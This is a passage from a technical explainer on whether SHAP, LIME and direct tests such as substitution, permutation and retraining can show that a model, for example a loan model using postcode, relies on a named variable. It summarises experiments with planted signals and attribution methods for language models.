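Even for f(x) = x, the sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction for the half of people below 0.5. Dividing the SHAP value by x minus its mean, as Ragodos and colleagues did, fixes this. For the curved function, however, the corrected sign is right for only 42% of people. That function's shape is realistic, because many real risks are highest or lowest somewhere in the middle of a feature's range.

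In later theoretical work, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced the explanation, given everything the auditor already knows, is less complex than the set consistent with that prior knowledge alone. The prior knowledge includes the prediction. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise.

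By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree must be shallow. Slopes are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if its slopes and curvature must be small. This result also covers every model the class allows, so it doesn't show how often a score misleads in practice. It does show that we need to know more about the model for a score to be informative.

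The objection is partly right. The theorem doesn't show that SHAP usually gets the direction wrong for a typical credit model, and the average-case bound allows it to be right most of the time. The theorem also concerns a test that uses the attributions for one case. An auditor who looks at many cases has more evidence, and may only want to know whether the model uses the feature. SHAP does well on that question for both one-variable functions, with mean absolute values of 0.25 and 0.26.

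Even if the objection holds, a lender can't rely on a single score to predict how one applicant's output would change if an input changed, because the score doesn't show whether the lender's model is one of the easy ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly instead.

### Which inferences are safe?

How much an auditor can infer from a marginal SHAP value depends on what else they know about the model:

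| What the auditor knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model's form | A score clearly above the noise, positive or negative, means the model uses the feature somewhere |
| The model is additive (a sum of one term per feature) | The difference between a feature's scores at two of its values is the change in output |
| The model is linear | The score divided by the feature's distance from its mean is the change in output per unit |

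The first inference holds because, as Ferrara notes, a feature that never changes the output gets a marginal SHAP score of zero. LIME also gives such a feature a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, but conditional SHAP can give it a nonzero score. "Somewhere" can include combinations of inputs that no applicant has.

Even for a linear model, a score of zero doesn't rule out reliance on the variable. If a person's value for the variable equals its mean, the score is zero whatever the coefficient. To check for reliance, the auditor then has to explain the output for someone with a different value.

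For a linear model, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the exact change in output per unit. If income in thousands has a mean of 40 and a person with an income of 50 gets a SHAP value of 0.05, each extra thousand adds 0.005 to the output. The calculation is also exact for a yes/no feature that has no interactions. In the loan model, payment history scores 0.100 for someone with a good record. A good record is 0.5 above the mean, so switching it changes the output by 0.2. Postcode interacts with income, so the calculation gives 0.35 when the actual change is 0.4.

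An additive model can respond to a feature along a curve. For f(x) = 4x(1 − x), the SHAP value is 0.29 at x = 0.6 and 0.17 at x = 0.7, and the difference of −0.12 equals the change in output. A plot of SHAP values against the feature therefore traces the model's response, up to a constant. The auditor needs at least two scores, because only the difference between them shows whether the output rises or falls.

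Few real models are exactly additive, and a plot of SHAP values can mislead when a model isn't. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts heart disease. It plots the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rise with age, which suggests that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. But increasing only that one patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The scores of other features can also change with age, just as income's score changed with the loan applicant's postcode.

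They suggest checking whether the model is close to additive among similar people. Within such a group, the auditor measures the variance of each feature's SHAP value among people with the same value for that feature. If that variance is at most ε for every feature, some additive model matches the real one with an average squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features.

In the loan model, applicants with a favourable postcode have postcode scores of 0.175 or 0.125, a variance of 0.000625. Income scores have the same variance, and payment history scores don't vary. The bound on the squared error is therefore 9 × 0.000625, or about 0.0056. The best additive model is off by 0.05 for every applicant, a squared error of 0.0025. The bound loosens quickly as features are added. With 20 features, the same variance would give a bound of 0.25, which is too loose to be useful for a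 probability.

Günther and colleagues therefore add a check to the plot. They vary the feature for every person in the group, record how the output changes, and draw the largest and smallest changes as an envelope around the SHAP values. For postcode in the loan model, the average SHAP value rises from −0.15 to 0.15, which suggests an effect of 0.3, and the envelope would show changes from 0.2 to 0.4. The auditor could conclude that a favourable postcode helps everyone, but not that it always matters more than payment history, which adds 0.2 for every applicant.

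## How often do the scores find reliance that is known to be there?

Theorems show that scores can mislead, but not how often they do so on the models people train. To measure this, researchers build models whose reliance they know. They make a signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, predict the target in the training data. After training, they check that the model uses the signal, for example by adding the tag to other images and seeing whether the predictions change. They then run LIME, SHAP or another method to see whether the signal gets a high score. A good experiment also includes models that ignore the signal, because otherwise a method that gives every tag a high score would seem to work perfectly.

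The check after training matters because a model may not use every signal that predicts the target. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from earlier work on pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The earlier researchers argued that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

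### The experiments in the LIME paper

LIME is well known for revealing that a classifier used the word "Posting" to recognise messages about atheism, but nobody planted that signal. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's scores for this classifier by asking online workers to read its explanations and mark words that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers had lost about 200 words on average and did much better on new web pages. Deleting words that a classifier ignores would not have helped, so LIME must have found some that it used. The experiment doesn't show how many harmful words LIME missed.

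Another experiment measured how often LIME misses words that a model uses. The researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews and limited each model to ten words per review, so they knew exactly which words it used. LIME found more than 90% of them on average. However, the experiment didn't penalize false alarms. LIME could list ten words for each review, so if the model had used only four, the other six didn't lower LIME's score.

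Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two simulations of users who distrust certain features. In the first, they labelled a random quarter of the features "untrustworthy" and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user tried to identify such predictions from the explanations alone. LIME did better than all three alternatives on every model tested. The test design favoured LIME, because the correct answer came from deleting words and observing the output, which is also how LIME computes its scores.

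In the second simulation, the researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. Each appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, except in the test data, where it appeared in 10% of both classes and so was useless. They then found pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. Across 800 runs, LIME helped a simulated user pick the better forest more often than a method that removes the most influential words one by one. The simulated user already knew which features were artificial, as an auditor who has named a variable in advance knows which one to look for.

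The husky and wolf study used real people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without LIME's explanations and then with them:

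| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, since two of the ten predictions were mistakes that hinted at it, one on a wolf without snow and one on a husky with snow. The students also never saw a classifier that worked properly, so we don't know whether LIME's explanations would have made them suspicious of that too.

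Later researchers used a similar set of husky and wolf images. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 work on explaining vision models, included a control condition with uninformative explanations to check whether explanations help simply by making people pay more attention. The uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, so the content of an explanation matters.

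### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each case they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of a single class. For example, they pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty group.

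To verify reliance, they added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the planted class. They treated the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% moved. For their "normal" models, the rate was below 10% for all three signals and every class.

The researchers tested four attribution methods that use gradients. They scored how similar each method's heatmap was to a correct map that highlighted only the signal. A score of 1 means the two are identical. For the hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. The methods could therefore find a visible signal if the image contained it, but not a subtle one.

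The heatmaps also produced false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged hand X-rays to normal models, the heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model relied on it.

The researchers compared heatmaps from normal models and models that relied on the tag, using images without the tag to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem. The evidence is less clear than this conclusion suggests. Three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which are weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But a user with only one model has no other heatmap to compare.

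The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might use a spurious signal, and others did not. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Relying model, no warning | Relying model, warning |
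|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a gradient heatmap) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (reliance on a concept the user defines) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations lowered people's confidence in the model with the known reliance from 4 to 3, which is the midpoint of the scale and not a rejection. Confidence fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV, a method in which the user supplies example images of a suspected concept, such as hospital tags, and gets a score for that concept. A warning did not help people who had only a heatmap.

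The study's main attribution tests did not include LIME or SHAP, so its results apply to them only indirectly. LIME and SHAP hide or replace parts of the input instead of measuring slopes, so their detection and false-alarm rates could be better or worse. The difficulty of noticing an unexpected signal is more likely to apply to LIME and SHAP, because people have to interpret their charts too.

### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

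Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations can contain evidence of a spurious signal even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which predicted from an explanation whether the model relied on the signal. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal ones on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where random guessing would give 50%.

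The accuracy with Integrated Gradients heatmaps was 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it stayed at 98% or more even for pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. The researchers saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

They also found a serious weakness in the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. Heatmaps made of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, close to the 1.000 of an ideal method. The noise was easy to spot from the second classifier's accuracy, which was 51%. These pictures were much simpler than X-rays, but the result is a reason not to read the similarity scores as detection rates.

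The reply is less useful for an audit than its accuracy figures suggest, because the classifier was trained on explanations of 70 models that relied on exactly the signal it was meant to detect. Building such a training set requires knowing the signal, and an auditor who knows it can look for it directly. Cardozo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP either.

### Image tests that included LIME and SHAP

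Zhou and colleagues devised a way to guarantee that a model relies on a known feature. They took photographs of two bird species and randomly relabelled them, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of the picture or changing its brightness. A model that gets more than 95% of test pictures right must be using the alteration, because without it the model could only guess and would get about 50% right.

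Of 100 models, 70 passed this accuracy check. For these, the researchers calculated the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, which included LIME, with an average of 69%. The altered region covered 40% of the picture on average, so randomly scattered scores would have put about 40% of the attribution there. SHAP's average was about halfway between chance and a perfect result.

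How well the methods did depended heavily on the type of signal. SHAP's scores for watermarks rose as the models became more accurate and so more reliant on them, but for most other combinations of method and signal the trend was weak or noisy. The methods were also often better at explaining a positive prediction based on a watermark than a negative one based on its absence. LIME works by hiding patches of the picture, so it can remove a watermark but can't add a missing one.

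A second study, *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), planted signals in chest X-rays. It trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. It evaluated the explanations only on images where adding or removing the signal reversed the prediction, which confirmed that the model relied on the signal in each one. Its main measure was the share of the signal's pixels that ranked among the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions.

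SHAP did best of the five post-hoc methods, including LIME. It was extremely good at finding tags but much worse at finding the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because SHAP scored patches of the image in this experiment, and a small tag fits inside a patch more easily than a long, thin line does. They recommend SHAP for checking an existing image classifier, although a model designed to be interpretable gave the most balanced results.

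A loan model is easier to audit than an image model in one respect, because postcode has its own column. The auditor doesn't have to draw patches around it or rely on a person to notice it in a picture.

### Tabular models with known contributions

For tabular data, researchers can write the model's formula themselves. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on 2,000 such formulas. They also used real data to train models that add up separate terms, so they could calculate each term's contribution to a prediction.

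Some terms involved several features, but the explanations gave each feature its own score, so the researchers added up the scores of the features in each such term. In the loan model, for example, they would compare the combined score of income and postcode with the combined contribution of all the terms containing either one. The test would not check how a method divided the credit between the two, which is what matters for an audit of postcode.

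They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of contributions have the same proportions and 1 if they are unrelated. The results for three real tabular datasets were:

| Dataset | Type of model | LIME error | SHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS reoffending data | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
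| COMPAS reoffending data | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit data | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit data | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |

Theory predicts SHAP's near-perfect results for additive models, because the researchers added back the averages that SHAP subtracts. The experiment confirms that the software computes the scores correctly.

LIME's errors are harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each LIME coefficient by the feature's value to get a contribution. For a curved term, this product can be far from the true contribution even if the coefficient describes the local slope well, so a large error doesn't mean LIME overlooked a feature the model used. On the 2,000 formulas, all the methods got worse as the number of features and interactions grew, but SHAP remained the best.

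LIME does better at avoiding false alarms. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that it gives an unused feature a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, and their proof holds for any additive model, even one with curved terms.

### Two results from 2026

In ordinary use nobody has planted a signal, so researchers test whether the scores fit the model's behaviour. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. They kept those with errors within 15% of the best, which left 16 and 27 models. For 50 cases per dataset, they shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the change in output with the LIME and SHAP scores:

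| Test | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changed the output more than shifting the bottom one | 94% | 94% | 74% | 80% |
| Average rank correlation between scores and changes in output | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| "Irrelevant" features whose shift still changed the output or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the top two scores were out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

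The third row is the most worrying for an auditor who wants to show that a model does not rely on a variable. Between 26% and 33% of the features with scores near zero affected the prediction or the explanation by more than the researchers' tolerance. With random scores the figure was 100%, but that comparison may make LIME and SHAP look better than they are, because random scores can change even if the prediction does not. Some of the 26% to 33% may come from changes in the explanation alone, including noise between runs.

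Spieker and colleagues warn that a violation doesn't prove the explainer wrong. If all the features matter to some extent, even the lowest-ranked one will have an effect. The results also depend on the size of the shift, and the shift can create unrealistic inputs.

A mismatch can arise even when SHAP is exactly right. Suppose a model computes 2x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and have mean zero. For a case with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, the SHAP values are 0.2 and 1.0. But increasing x₁ by 1 raises the output by 2, while increasing x₂ by 1 raises it by only 1. The order is reversed because SHAP measures how far each feature's value moves the output from its average, while the test measures the response to a fixed change. An auditor who wants to know how the model responds to a fixed change should still take such failures seriously, whatever their cause.

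*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) reached a more favourable result with a deletion curve, which plots how far a model's predictions move as features are removed in order of their scores. If the scores are good, the curve rises steeply at first. The study applied this test to six models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by land and sea, using 5,964 shipments and 47 features. Removing a feature meant replacing it with its average in the training data.

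| Five features removed | Average change in predicted probability | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Most of the features are yes/no indicators, such as whether the shipment is going to Zambia, and replacing them with an average gives fractions that no real shipment has. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features, so the change for SHAP fell from about 3.9 times the change for random features to about 3.3 times. This method can still produce impossible shipments, such as one with two destinations.

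Random deletion is a weak baseline here. Most of the 47 features barely mattered in any of the models, and 14 of the 38 destination countries had fewer than 20 shipments each, so a random set of five will usually consist mostly of such features. The result shows that LIME and SHAP can pick out an influential group of features, but not that they rank every feature correctly.

Deletion curves can also miss a feature that the model uses, as Zhou and colleagues describe. Suppose a model approves applicants who have either a high income or a favourable postcode, and one applicant has both. Removing either feature alone leaves the decision unchanged, so whichever is removed first looks useless. Retraining the model after each deletion doesn't solve the problem. If the original model used only postcode and the retrained one predicted equally well from wealth, the unchanged accuracy would wrongly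 suggest that the original did not rely on postcode.

The two 2026 results are compatible because the freight study tested the top-ranked features as a group, while Spieker and colleagues also tested individual low-ranked features. Suppose five features can each change a score by 0.10 and postcode can change it by 0.02. A method that ranks the five first and gives postcode a score near zero will do very well on a deletion curve, even though postcode affects the output. Spieker and colleagues' deletion test supports this reading, because on both datasets the output changed more when the features with the highest SHAP scores were removed first than when those with the lowest were.

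### When the auditor names the variable in advance

An auditor who names postcode before the test avoids the hardest part of the task, recognising an unexpected signal, and can choose suitable cases. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, and the output that the signal should favour. For the loan model, that means scoring applicants with favourable and unfavourable postcodes, and including enough people from any small group in which postcode might matter more.

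The auditor no longer has to depend on someone noticing a pattern in a chart, which people do unreliably. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared ways of presenting explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts, and found that showing the attribution values as numbers made people slightly better at detecting bias, by 0.22 standard deviations. If the results followed bell curves, a random person who saw the numbers would do better than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time.

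Extra information can also distract people from a problem. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether adding information such as accuracy statistics to an explanation could persuade users that a biased model was fair and useful. As the title indicates, it could. An auditor can guard against this by writing down a limit on the model's reliance on postcode before seeing any charts.

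A low score is inconclusive even when you know which variable to check. Spieker and colleagues found that many low-ranked features still had effects, so a near-zero score for postcode isn't enough to clear it. A score well above the noise is much stronger evidence that the model uses an input column.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing the real model, which involves training models that are certain to use a known feature and checking that the explainer finds it. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides software for similar tests on handcrafted models and compares methods including LIME and KernelSHAP. An auditor could run the planned analysis on loan models built with postcode effects of different sizes, and on some that ignore postcode. If the analysis flagged all of 60 models with an effect at the limit, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such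 models.

The planted effects should include the kinds of reliance the auditor is worried about. LIME would easily pass a dry run in which postcode added 0.6 for every applicant, but at its default settings it would fail one modelled on the lender, where postcode adds 0.6 only for the self-employed.

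## Which direct tests can confirm or overturn the verdict?

A direct test changes or removes the named variable and measures the effect on the model's output or accuracy. Direct tests can give opposite verdicts on the same model. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for several of them, notes that each importance score measures reliance under one intervention, such as shuffling a feature or refitting the model.

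### Changing only the named variable

The simplest test is to submit the same application twice with different postcodes and compare the outputs. For the loan model, eight submissions cover every possible applicant. Changing the postcode moves the score by 0.4 or 0.2, depending on income, while changing the payment history always moves it by 0.2. Postcode always matters at least as much as payment history, so the test confirms the verdict from SHAP that the model fails the credit officers' standard.

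Testing a numerical feature requires trying more than two values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* made 20 copies of each case and varied one feature across them, by up to a tenth of its full range above or below the original value. It then treated the model's outputs for these copies as the truth when judging SHAP and LIME.

Substitution needs no repayment records, background data or access to the model's internals. Its main weakness is that it covers only the cases and values the auditor tries. If postcode matters only for the 2% of applicants who are self-employed, the auditor has to test 149 random applicants to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Like a deletion curve, substitution can miss a feature's influence when another feature can produce the same decision, as when either a high income or a favourable postcode is enough for approval. Changing the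 entry for sex also won't reveal that a model infers sex from occupation.

### How many queries are enough?

Bilodeau and colleagues, who recommend repeated queries over attributions, calculate how many the auditor needs. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature. The auditor tries n random values within a distance δ of the original and flags the model if the output ever moves. A model that ignores the feature in this range never gets flagged. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere in the range, the probability of catching it is

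sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The change is visible in a fraction 2ε/(Lδ) of the range, because the output takes up that much of the range rising to ε and falling back. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may matter only in combination, such as the pixels of a watermark. For ten features, the share falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 queries.

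However, an auditor rarely knows L. A decision tree's output can jump, so no value of L holds, and the queries may miss a narrow band of values where the output changes. Yes/no variables such as postcode avoid this problem because the auditor can try both values.

### Shuffling the variable or retraining without it

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much worse a model predicts after the auditor shuffles one column of the data:

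PIⱼ = (1/N) × Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the real outcome and L is now a measure of error. If the loan model's scores are the true chances of repayment and L is the squared error, shuffling postcode raises the average error by 0.05 and shuffling payment history raises it by 0.02.

Permutation importance requires repayment records, and it measures only reliance that improves predictions. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to its output for a favourable postcode, although postcode is unrelated to repayment or the other inputs. Its predictions are equally bad before and after postcode is shuffled, so postcode's permutation importance is zero. An auditor looking for unjustified reliance should therefore also record how much shuffling changes the outputs.

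Retraining without the variable is known as LOCO (leave one covariate out). *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it as the difference in error between a model f₋ⱼ, trained without feature j, and the original:

LOCOⱼ = (1/n) × Σ [ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

LOCO shows whether the lender could predict as well without postcode. Its major practical limitation, according to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), is that it requires training a new model for each feature. That matters less for an audit of one named variable, provided the lender agrees to retrain.

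Correlated features can reverse the verdict of these tests. Take the postcode model from the retraining example, which ignores household wealth although wealth matches postcode for 90% of applicants:

| Test | Postcode | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: change in output | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Permutation: rise in squared error | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Conditional permutation: rise in squared error | 0.013 | 0.020 |
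| Retraining without the feature: rise in squared error | 0 | 0.010 |

The model fails the credit officers' standard under substitution and ordinary permutation, but passes under conditional permutation and retraining. Conditional permutation shuffles postcodes only among people with the same wealth, so most applicants keep their postcode. A model retrained without postcode uses wealth instead and predicts equally well.

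*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) presents LOCO as a way to measure how much a given model relies on a feature. The zero in the table shows that LOCO can't do this when a substitute feature is available. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, suggest removing correlated features together. Retraining without both postcode and wealth raises the error by 0.032, which shows their joint importance but not which of them the model uses.

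Ordinary permutation can instead exaggerate the importance of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch attribute this to impossible inputs, such as pregnant men, which are also a problem for marginal SHAP. They simulated 2,000 cases in which five features had equal effects and two of them had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. The ranking stayed correct for linear models.

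The exaggeration can be large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained a linear regression with interaction terms on Boston house prices. The permutation importance of a zoning variable was about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. The importance fell to 0.72 when they shuffled only the part of the variable that the other features could not predict. SHAP exaggerated too, giving the tax rate a score of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6.0, because some of the altered inputs produced absurd predictions, including a price of −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

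Zhu and Apley (2025) warn in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that conditional methods, such as restricting the shuffle, can substantially understate the importance of correlated features, as happens to postcode in the table.

### Plotting the model's response

A partial dependence plot shows the average output when the auditor gives every case the same value x of the feature:

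PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to x)

In the partial dependence plot for the original loan model, the average prediction rises from 0.35 to 0.65 as postcode changes from unfavourable to favourable. The plot shows the average direction and shape of the response, but opposite effects on different applicants can cancel out, as they can in SHAP values. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each applicant, would show both effects.

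Partial dependence plots also use unrealistic combinations of values when features are correlated. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this. To plot the effect of income, for example, the auditor divides incomes into narrow intervals. For the interval from 40,000 to 50,000, the auditor takes only the people who earn that much, runs the model on each of them with income set to 40,000 and then to 50,000, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest gives the curve.

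ALE is less useful for yes/no variables, where the only possible step covers the whole range. Borgonovo and colleagues turned ALE into an importance score and found that the score depended on the choice of intervals and was far from the true values in a simulation with correlated features. Zhu and Apley propose a different ALE-based score, which they say avoids both unrealistic inputs and understated importance.

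### Cases where the cue points to the wrong answer

An auditor with labelled data can also check a model's accuracy on cases where a suspect cue is misleading. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a toxic-comment classifier based on the language model BERT was right 92.6% of the time overall. The researchers divided the comments into 16 groups by whether they were toxic and which of eight identities (such as a religion or race) they mentioned, and accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%.

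A gap like this shows that some people bear more of the errors, which substitution can't reveal. But the gap doesn't prove that the cue causes those errors, because comments in the worst group might be harder to classify for other reasons. The test also requires enough labelled cases that contradict the cue, and these are rare when the correlation is strong.

UNMASK combines this kind of evidence with direct changes to the text. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The method has three main stages:

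1. **Find candidate cues.** GPT-4o read training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can detect the pattern in any text. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the researchers kept ten that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
2. **Screen them on contradicting cases.** The researchers took sentence pairs that contained the cue but had a different correct label from the one it suggests. They checked whether the model chose the suggested label more often than it did when the cue was absent.
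3. **Edit the texts.** GPT-4o removed the cue while trying to preserve the meaning. Code checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label still applied. The cue counted as verified if the model's probability for the suggested label fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

All ten cues passed the screen for both models, but the edits verified only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The screen alone would therefore have given a longer list of faults. Four of the cues show the range of results:

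| Cue | Odds ratio in the data | Edited pairs | Average fall for BERT | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share over half their words | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 points | Neither |

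The odds ratio measures how strongly the cue is associated with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue that is strongly associated with a label in the data. They are right about this, but the row is weak evidence for it. The average fall was larger than for the verified cue above it, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is therefore fairer to describe the cue as "not verified" than as "not used".

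On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 testable cues passed, although words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with the label. The classifier may still rely on those words, because the edits kept each review's sentiment and it could give the same answer based on the new wording.

Human reviewers checked 100 edited texts and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the cue. A full run cost about $9.54 in model calls. The edits can still change other properties of a text, and the program often removed several cues at once, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any single cue. UNMASK also can't find cues that are hard to express as code, such as a writer's style.

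### What changes for large language models

For a large language model, the features are words or passages, and deleting one changes the meaning of the rest. The output is a sequence of words, so the auditor first has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability of one particular answer. Each altered prompt also requires another call to the model.

Removing fragments of words produces broken text, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to switch whole sentences on and off. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replace words instead. Their method keeps some words unchanged and uses a language model to fill in the rest, producing 20 fluent variants of each text.

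LIME-LLM was tested on 150 texts labelled by BERT classifiers, using AUC to measure how well the scores picked out the words that people considered important. Its AUC was 34% to 135% higher than LIME's. The largest gain was on a test of grammatical errors, but LIME-LLM reached only 0.598 there, which implies about 0.25 for LIME, far worse than the 0.5 of a random ranking. Agreement with people is also a poor measure for an audit, because if a classifier relied on an irrelevant word, a correct explanation would highlight that word and score lower.

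A model's prediction is easier to explain when the prompt is a table turned into text. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) listed each case's features in a prompt and asked for a single probability. They used four small open models (3 to 9 billion parameters) to predict bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licences. Each explanation took about 440 model calls with a version of SHAP that samples orders of features, while they estimated that KernelSHAP would take 2,205. Explaining the predictions for 250 loan applicants therefore took about 110,000 calls. Changing one field for each of those applicants and comparing the outputs before and after the change would take 500.

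The researchers also asked the models whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. When the models had to give a reason, their answers matched the direction of the SHAP values for 29% to 57% of features, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of which inputs it relies on, at least for small models like these. But the researchers treated the SHAP values as the correct answers, and a substitution test would have been a better standard.

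Here too, models with similar feature rankings can differ in the direction of a feature's effect. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found that three language models and a conventional tree model relied on similar features to predict loan repayment. However, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in the tree model and lowered it in all the language models.

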